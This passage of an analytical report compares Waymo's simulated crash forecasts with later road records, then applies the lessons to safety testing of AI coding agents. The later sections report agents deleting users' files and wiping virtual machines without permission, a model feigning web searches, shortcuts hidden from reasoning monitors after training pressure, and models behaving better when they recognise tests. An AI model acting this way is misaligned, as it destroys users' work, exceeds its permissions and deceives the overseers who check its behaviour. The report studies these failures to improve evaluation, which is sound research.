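The Volvo simulator also used ideal sensors, and the researchers adjusted their range to match the distance at which the real car had detected obstacles. This is a sensible way to check planning and braking separately, but it leaves detection errors out of the comparison. The study tested only one version of the software, so it can't show whether the simulator would rank two versions correctly. To test that, a regulator could ask the manufacturer to use the simulator to predict how an update will change the smallest gap in a set of staged conflicts, then run both versions on the track.

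## Simulated crash forecasts compared with later road records

The most direct way to test a simulator is to use it to forecast a crash rate before driverless cars are deployed, then compare the forecast with the crashes that follow. Waymo has published enough data for a rough version of this test.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", which estimate how often Waymo's cars would collide in a given area without a human driver. Waymo sometimes runs the software on recordings of past trips. It also tests cars on public roads with a trained operator, and simulates only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The company considers these supervised drives highly credible evidence because the software controlled the car for nearly all of the distance.

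### From a takeover to a simulated collision

Counterfactual simulation means simulating what would have happened if one thing had been different. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo does it. In one example, the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing, with another car following behind. The operator judges that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again.

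1. Waymo loads the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover into a simulator and runs the software version that was driving at the time. The simulated car continues to slow down.
2. A program checks whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. The following car never slowed, because the operator had sped up, so its recorded path runs into the simulated car.
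3. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how people react to a conflict. The simulated driver brakes or swerves after a delay, within the limits of what drivers and vehicles can do.
4. If the two cars still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from what the car hit, at what speed and at what angle.

Waymo used the 2019 software because newer versions already reflected lessons from the same takeovers. Testing newer versions on those takeovers would have overstated their performance.

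### Contacts over 6.1 million miles

The data cover 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. All the driving was around Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements.

The cars had 20 real contacts, and the simulations added 27. Two of the real contacts happened after the operator had taken over and would have been somewhat worse if the operator had not. Schwall and colleagues count the simulated versions of those two instead of the real ones, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

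| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reverses into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

An operator can do little to stop another vehicle from hitting the car from behind, which happened in all but one of the rear-end contacts. But an operator can brake for a driver who pulls out of a side road, so almost all the crossing and turning collisions appear only in the simulations. Anyone who looked only at the actual contacts would have concluded that Waymo's cars hardly ever crashed at junctions.

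Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated. In all eight, another driver had broken a traffic rule. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

### One reaction per driver

For these results, Waymo's model gave each simulated person a single reaction, although real people vary. Suppose the test car and a car 12 metres behind it are both travelling at 13 metres per second. The test car brakes to a stop, and the following driver brakes equally hard after a delay. They collide if the delay is longer than 0.92 seconds. If 30% of drivers take longer than that, we would expect 30 collisions in 100 such takeovers. A model in which everyone reacts in 0.8 seconds predicts none, and one in which everyone reacts in 1 second predicts 100.

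The head-on collision also depended on how Waymo assumed the other driver would react. Late at night, a driver was coming the wrong way in the test car's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour, because Waymo assumed the driver was too impaired or tired to react. If Waymo had assumed a normal reaction, this collision, one of the eight most severe contacts, might not have occurred in the simulation.

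Mistakes among the takeovers with no simulated contact could matter more, because there were so many of them. The 27 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulation missed a collision in one in 1,000 of them, the total would rise from 47 contacts to at least 74. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that errors can make the count too high or too low. For example, a distracted driver might have crashed where the simulated one braked in time.

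### The driverless record in Phoenix and San Francisco

Dividing 47 contacts by 6.1 million miles gives about 7.7 contacts per million miles. This is the natural estimate of how often vehicles running the 2019 software would have made contact with something without operators, though Waymo did not issue it as a forecast.

The 65,000 driverless miles are the closest match in place and time, but they are far too few to test the estimate. At 7.7 contacts per million miles, we would expect 0.5 contacts over that distance, and there was one. The later records cover much more driving.

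| Driving | Contacts per million miles | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area, mostly 2019, actual and simulated | 7.7 | Every contact |
| First million driverless miles, Arizona and California | 20 | Every contact |
| Driverless in Phoenix, to October 2023 | 7.1 | Crashes reported to NHTSA |
| Driverless in San Francisco, to October 2023 | 19.4 | Crashes reported to NHTSA |
| Driverless in Phoenix, June 2025 to April 2026 | about 2.9 | Crashes reported to NHTSA, mostly under narrower rules |

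The figure for the first million miles comes from *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives the two rates up to October 2023. The last row uses crash counts and estimated mileage from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

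The 2023 rate for Phoenix, 7.1, is close to 7.7 partly by luck. NHTSA's rules covered only crashes with actual or alleged damage or injury, while the 2019 data include every contact. Nine of the 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles caused no damage. If the same share of the 2019 contacts caused none, only about 4.2 per million miles would have been reportable, and the estimate would have been 40% too low. By 2023 the software had also changed, and the cars were driving on roads with speed limits of up to 50 miles per hour.

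The drop to 2.9 is also weak evidence about the forecast, because NHTSA introduced its $1,000 damage threshold in June 2025. When Kusano and colleagues left out crashes that changed neither party's speed by at least 1 mile per hour, the Phoenix rate for 2023 fell from 7.1 to 3.2. The new rules might therefore explain the whole drop.

The rate of 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles is too far above the 2019 rate of 7.7 per million to be due to chance. One likely reason is that some of those driverless miles were in San Francisco, where the later rate of reported crashes was 2.7 times that in Phoenix. Another is parking, which accounts for 40% of the 20 contacts. The 2019 data contain only two contacts with reversing vehicles, the type most common in car parks. Without the parking contacts in the driverless data and the reversing contacts in the 2019 data, the rates are 12 and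 7.4 per million miles, and chance could explain the difference.

### Airbag crashes and junctions

The 2019 estimate looks much less accurate for severe crashes. Eight airbag-level contacts in 6.1 million miles is 1.3 per million. On its safety page in early 2026, Waymo gave a rate of 0.28 per million for its driverless cars in Phoenix, so the 2019 estimate was almost five times too high. The page gave a rate of 1.38 for human drivers. A regulator who relied on the 2019 estimate would have expected Waymo's cars to be about as dangerous as human drivers by this measure, but the cars' later rate was 80% lower than the human rate.

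Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a rate of 0.28 per million miles would produce about 1.7 such crashes in 6.1 million miles instead of eight. Other drivers may have reacted too poorly in the simulation, or airbags may have deployed too readily. The software may also have improved. Waymo uses simulated collisions to find faults and adds every disengagement to its library of tests. If engineers fix the faults behind a forecast, it should be too high for later software, even if it was correct for the version it described. The published data are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

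The simulations identified a real hazard at intersections for the operators to watch, but they probably also overstated how often later software would crash there. Crossing and turning collisions made up 15 of the 47 contacts in the 2019 data and five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag. None of the 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles was related to an intersection. At the 2019 rate, there would have been about 2.5, with about a 9% chance of none. In Waymo's more recent record, injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark.

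### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Test driving on this scale contains too few serious crashes to forecast their rate, so Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed the crashes from police files. The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and roles that a Waymo car could not take, such as that of a motorcyclist, which left 72 crashes.

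They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, and the responder is the one who had to react.

| Role given to Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Collision unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it started a simulation from a speeding driver's position, it might reach the junction after the other car had gone and avoid the crash just by being late. The researchers therefore chose a starting point from which the two cars would collide if neither reacted.

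In the three unchanged collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path. In one of these four, the software cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%.

Some of the researchers' choices made the test harder. The other driver never tried to avoid the collision, and the researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. Other choices probably made it easier. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and the reconstructions contained little surrounding traffic that could have blocked the car's view. Scanlon and colleagues note that the software only narrowly avoided some of the intersection crashes.

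The original drivers in the initiator role had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. A car can avoid many of these crashes just by obeying traffic lights and staying in its lane, so the perfect score for initiators is limited evidence that it can handle difficult situations.

The responder cases are more demanding. In a follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) compared the software with NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive human driver, in the 16 hardest of these cases, where the car had to brake or swerve urgently. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10, but 16 cases are too few to show which is better. The result suggests that much of the predicted benefit in these emergencies comes from paying attention, which many drivers in fatal crashes fail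 to do.

### Agreement in direction and in rate

Across both roles, the software avoided 84 of 91 collisions (92%). The later road record looks similar. In early 2026, Waymo's safety page listed 0.02 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles for its cars and 0.23 for human drivers, a reduction of about 91%. For Phoenix alone, the rates were 0.02 and 0.12, a reduction of about 80%. (The Japanese version of the page labels these figures as police-reported crashes, but they are far too low for that and appear to be serious-injury crashes.) The Phoenix figure is very uncertain because Waymo had driven only about 69 million driverless miles there by the end of 2025, so a rate of 0.02 means one or two crashes.

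The Chandler simulations and the road record both indicate that Waymo's cars reduce serious crashes. But the simulations could hardly have predicted anything else, because they included only crashes that had really happened. The software could prevent these crashes or fail to, but it could not add any. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and an automated fleet avoids 92 of these but causes 120 new ones by failing in ways that people don't. The Chandler method would predict a 92% reduction, while the number of serious crashes would rise to 128. Scanlon and colleagues warn that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety.

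Even when a simulator could predict an increase in crashes, predicting the direction of the change is much easier than predicting the crash rate. If the true reduction is 95%, forecasts of a 10% and a 99% reduction both have the correct direction. Out of 100 crashes, five would actually remain, compared with 90 under the first forecast and one under the second.

The simulations and the later road record also cover different software. Waymo said in *Replaying real life* (2021) that the version it had simulated in the Chandler crashes was the one then on the road. The later record combines that version with years of updates.

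### Forecasts without a published outcome

Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Wayve and Tesla do not appear to have published crash-rate forecasts alongside the later road records of the same software, nor does any regulator appear to have done so. No public study appears to have tested whether policies that fail more often in simulation later have more disengagements. No known public source gives both simulated and real crash rates for several driving policies, so outsiders can't calculate how well simulators rank policies by crash risk.

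Waymo probably has some of the data needed to compare crash forecasts with road records. It wrote in 2020 that it sets limits on the rates of unwanted events before a launch and then monitors whether its cars stay within them, but it did not publish the limits. Kusano and colleagues say that road data can help confirm earlier predictions, but they compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers rather than with a forecast.

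Academic researchers do publish forecasts, but for software that is hard to test on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates that Autoware's planning software would have 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, even with perfect information about its surroundings. *TeraSim* says its results validate the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but producing an estimate doesn't show that it is right. Checking it would take about 24,000 miles of unsupervised driving, and nobody could responsibly run that test because the software would crash about 100 times at the forecast rate.

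### Data for a proper test

A company could run a proper test by giving a regulator its forecasts before each release. Each forecast would state the expected crash rate at every level of severity, separately for each software version and area. Once the cars had driven, the regulator would calculate the expected number of crashes:

E = Σ_v Σ_a f(v, a) × m(v, a)

Here f(v, a) is the forecast rate for version v in area a, and m(v, a) is the distance that version drove there. With this formula, the company could keep updating its software during the test, as long as it made a new forecast for every version.

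Suppose the forecasts average 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet drives 40 million miles, so the expected number of injury crashes, E, is 20. If the forecasts are right, the actual count should fall between 12 and 29 about 95% of the time. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the count will exceed 29 about 95% of the time, so the test will almost always detect the error. If the true rate is only 25% above the forecast, the count will exceed 29 less than one time in five, so the test will usually miss the error.

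The forecast and the road record would have to count the same events. A simulator produces impact speeds and angles, whereas crash reports contain injuries and damage. The company should therefore apply the same severity model to real and simulated crashes, and the people who grade the real crashes should not know the forecast. The company should also forecast each type of crash separately, since errors in different types can cancel out in the total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) already sorts Waymo's crashes into eleven types, which the forecasts could also use.

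A company could check its model of human reactions without any new driving. No operator takes over when a driverless car has a close encounter, so the recording shows how the other person really reacted. The company could simulate thousands of these encounters, starting a few seconds before each one and withholding what happened next, and count how often the model correctly predicts a contact or a near miss. The test would need to include encounters that ended safely, because a model that always predicts a collision would get a perfect score on a set of crashes.

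To check whether simulators rank policies correctly, a regulator would need forecasts and road records for several policies in the same area. Successive versions from one company may be too similar to tell apart, since even a 20% difference in injury crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles to confirm. Systems from different companies probably differ more. Companies' crash reports to NHTSA already identify the software version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses these reports to sort 648 Waymo crashes into three versions, but has to estimate the mileage from company-wide totals. A regulator would still need each version's mileage in each city, as well as the forecasts.

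## Lessons for safety evaluations of general AI systems

Developers of language models infer real-world risk from test results, much as developers of driving policies do. Before a release, they run the new model on test requests and count the harmful responses, which helps them decide whether to go ahead. More can go wrong when the model works as an agent, because it can then run commands, edit files and operate other software instead of only writing text.

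In July 2026, a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory during a cleanup task he had given it on his Mac. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work got a directory path wrong and ran a command to delete everything under it. A test to predict such deletions has the same parts as a crash test in a simulator.

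| Part of the inference | Driving policy | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scored event | Simulated collision | Deletion the user did not allow |
| Scenario | Road layout and other road users | Request, files and permissions |
| Exposure | Encounters per million miles | Such requests per 100,000 tasks |
| Simulator | Models of sensors, vehicle and traffic | Copies or imitations of files and tools |
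| Training pressure | Training on the safety cost | Reward for leaving users' work alone |
| Real outcome | Crashes per million miles | Unauthorised deletions per 100,000 tasks |

### What counts as a harmful deletion

OpenAI tests for destructive actions by inserting changes that represent the user's work while the model does a coding task. The model has to finish the task without overwriting them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an avoidance score of 0.83 for Sol and 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. If the scores are shares of runs, failures rose from 12% to 17%. Both models got 0.44 on a second score, which also requires a correct solution, so a developer who looked only at the second score would have seen no change.

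Shumer's loss was of a different kind. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that in most of the deletions users reported, the model tried to redefine the setting that holds the home directory's address to create a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. A model could make this mistake even if it left every inserted edit alone.

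*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted tables from live company databases while helping to find bugs. The deletions were authorised and harmless, because both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. But the agents also had permission to delete tables that mattered, and no check would have stopped them. Counting only actual harm misses that danger, much as time to collision misses the danger of tailgating when the car ahead doesn't brake. Counting every destructive command would catch such cases but would also raise false alarms.

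Many coding benchmarks check only whether the finished program works. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) examined what else agents did and found that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks, often while appearing to complete the task. Capability results can also depend on the scoring rule. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the evaluator METR estimated that Sol could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if shortcuts such as finding hidden test cases counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

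### Test requests and everyday requests

The mix of situations in AI safety tests can differ from everyday use even more than generated crashes differ from recorded ones. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents with AI agents. Researchers staged 89 of them as attacks on real products, and 76 of those attacks used prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads). Another 72 incidents harmed someone in actual use. Only two of these involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases.

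A test suite built from the researchers' attacks would therefore contain few ordinary cleanup tasks. The real incidents are also a skewed sample, because people readily notice a missing folder but may never discover that data was stolen.

OpenAI's standard tests have a similar bias, because they use conversations that earlier models handled badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled at random instead and compared their forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI's production evaluations also drew on real conversations, and the Longterm Wiki dates earlier findings from them to December 2025.

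The researchers randomly sampled recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same grader graded real conversations with the new model. Random sampling accounts for exposure because common requests appear in the sample more often than rare ones.

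The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and real rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the busy and quiet junctions, this correlation can be high just because some behaviours are always more common than others. A better test is to compare the simulation with a naive forecast that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation beat the naive forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours and was no better on average.

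Simulation was more useful when the real rate of a behaviour had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the naive forecast for 8 of 11 behaviours. The direction of such a change is what a developer most needs to know about an update, and simulation predicted it correctly in 12 of 13 cases for disallowed content. Tests built from difficult conversations got 7 of the 13 right, about what chance would give. This is a small sample. The researchers also updated the method after GPT-5.4 was released, although they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

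The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

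The same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate, so comparing them would not reveal errors that affect both equally. If the grader missed half of all bad replies, the two rates would still agree. By contrast, simulated collisions and crash reports come from separate sources.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because an unreleased model that might delete a database should not get access to a real one. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each command. They gave this simulator a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original session, records of past commands and read-only access to some services. They asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had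 none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated coding session can look real and still give the wrong rate of data deletion, just as a realistic simulated image can make a driving network brake too late. For GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI could also compare simulated results with real outcomes. It simulated its own employees' coding sessions and graded the results on a severity scale. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation indicated that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size.

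In one real case, an employee allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and wiped work on them. Some of that work may have been permanently lost.

OpenAI calls the rates low but does not give them. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports destructive behaviour in the simulation at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, the simulated rate rose about sixfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while failures on the destructive-actions test rose by less than half. Both measures gave a warning before users lost files, but they differed on how much worse the behaviour had become. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' sessions are not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the model differently.

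### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read complete sessions and say whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the session | Classified as a test | Reasoning about how it would be assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
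| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| Public coding benchmark (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 29.06% |

The first column measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It does not show whether the model was thinking about tests while it worked. The second column comes closer to measuring that, and the gap between tests and real use is again very large.

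Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI says that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised by the Longterm Wiki, researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, and its measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Training can increase this awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a training run during which it rose from 2% to 20.6%.

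An agent that recognises tests could appear much safer in testing than it is in use. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in one out of every 1,000 tasks it believes are real, and never in tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will on average make one such deletion per 100,000 tasks in testing and 95 per 100,000 in use. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the testing rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

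### Forecasting rare deletions

Realistic requests do not help detect a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, extrapolate to such failures with extreme value theory. A single reply is either harmful or harmless, but a developer can send the same request many times. The share of harmful replies, p, is the request's elicitation probability. The researchers measure p for a few hundred requests and convert it to a score that is higher for riskier requests:

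ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share S of requests that score above ψ:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the riskiest request among n, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert back to p. Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the developer measured the first two rows and extrapolated the rest.

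| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it leads to a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 360 |
| 1 million | 4.7 | 1 in 110 |

Like the crash estimates based on near misses, the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second measurement had been 1 in 5,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 1 in 106.

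Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error across settings was a factor of 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Those errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

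They also gave a model 100,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. But they acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does when it has more freedom.

In one respect, the method is better justified than extrapolation from near misses, because it extrapolates from the measured probability of the harmful act itself rather than that of a milder event.

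The method has so far been shown to work only for larger numbers of the same kind of request. The test requests and the later ones came from the same generator, so the study does not show what happens when customers start giving an agent new kinds of work or wider permissions. Measuring p is also much harder for agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities. An agent may run hundreds of commands before a deletion, and many different sequences of commands can lead to one. If the chance of a deletion were 1 in 10,000, a developer measuring it by repetition would need about 100,000 full runs of a single task to see ten.

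### Training against the score

OpenAI's test for destructive actions is close to a task it has trained models on. During the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward if it did not undo them. OpenAI then developed the test to check that this training had worked. The test is reasonable for that purpose, but its similarity to the training makes a high score weaker evidence that a model will avoid other harmful deletions, such as deleting a home directory.

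Calculator hacking also seems to have come from a reward. The forum user Jayjader quotes a passage from OpenAI's earlier work in which the company blames a bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool during training.

Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on what a model writes in its reasoning. It looked for signs that the model was taking shortcuts to a good score. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

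Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first group and 80 of the second. A monitor that reads the reasoning would report a 10% fall in shortcuts, and one that counts suspicious words would report a much bigger improvement. But unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini.

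Google's result gives reason to doubt that a falling count of bad behaviour means a model is behaving better. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in discussing GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that conventional tests before release cannot settle this question and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

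### Where the analogy with driving fails

Crashes can be counted per mile driven, but AI agents have no equally good measure of exposure. Sottiaux refers to "a handful of reports" of deleted files, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* says OpenAI considers them extremely rare. Ten deletions in a million sessions would be a rate of one per 100,000, but most of the reported cases happened with full access and no sandbox, the barrier that confines an agent to certain files. If only 10,000 sessions ran that way, ten deletions would be one per 1,000. OpenAI has not said how many sessions did. Sessions are also an inconsistent unit, since they last from a minute to several days. There is no human benchmark either, because nobody knows how often human programmers wipe their own files.

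Crashes are also easier to notice than some of the harm AI agents cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the reports showed whether and when users noticed, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of hidden damage is probably higher, because people can only report problems that someone has noticed. Delay matters because the damage is often permanent. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover the data.

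The crash-rate formula also fails under deliberate misuse, because attackers search for inputs that cause failures, whereas pedestrians don't look for the combination of clothing and lighting that a car fails to detect. An attacker who finds the one request in a million that makes an agent wipe a company's server will send it repeatedly, so its frequency in past use is a poor guide to the risk.

Driving offers only a weak parallel to an AI system recognizing that it is being tested. The policy that comma.ai trained detected flaws in its simulated images, but it used them to steer back to the recorded path, not to drive more carefully during testing.

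In other respects, language models are easier to evaluate than cars. A chatbot under test receives real text, so the test doesn't need to simulate cameras or tyres, and evaluators can give several models the same conversation. Real outcomes also accumulate much faster than crashes. A popular chatbot has enough conversations in a day to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000. This is why OpenAI could compare 60 forecasts with outcomes, while no driving company appears to have published any such comparison.

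Production logs therefore supply part of what the analogy lacks, and a gradual release can limit the harm while they accumulate. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few employees a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single commands. It says that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. The surrogate-endpoint test requires this kind of evidence, in which a change in the score is followed by a change in the outcome, but OpenAI gives no rates.

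A small release, like a small fleet, can be too small to reveal rare failures. By the rule of three, 30,000 tasks without a serious deletion are compatible with a rate as high as one in 10,000. At ten million tasks a day, that would be 1,000 serious deletions daily.

Public incident reports come from outside the company, so they can reveal failures that its grader misses. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records the Sol deletions. Such reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but we cannot calculate a failure rate from them without knowing the number of sessions.

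### Practices the evidence supports

Developers should score side effects separately from task success. For a coding agent, that means checking every file it could access for changes after each task. Some tests should also run with full access and no sandbox, because customers use agents that way even when the documentation advises against it.

Developers should draw most test requests at random from recent use, then add extra requests from the riskiest settings and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If 1% of sessions involve permission to delete important data, a developer could run half the tests on such sessions and give each failure there a weight of 0.02. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures but have not yet tried it. Developers should test attacks separately, using people or programs that adapt to the model's defences.

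Developers should commit to forecasts before release and keep them checkable afterwards. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that, by its own account, it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. Keeping the old simulation and grader working until the comparison is finished would avoid this. People should also check a sample of the replies that the grader passed, because the comparison won't reveal an error that the grader makes on both simulated and real replies.

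Google's training run is a good reason to exclude a model's written reasoning from the reward and to reserve at least one test that is unlike any of the training.

Outside researchers can make some forecasts of model misbehavior without company data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. That is accurate enough for a rough outside check on a company's claims about a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the method works for agents.

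For agents, companies would have to publish more data themselves. The most useful addition would be the number of sessions in each permission mode, alongside the number of confirmed deletions.
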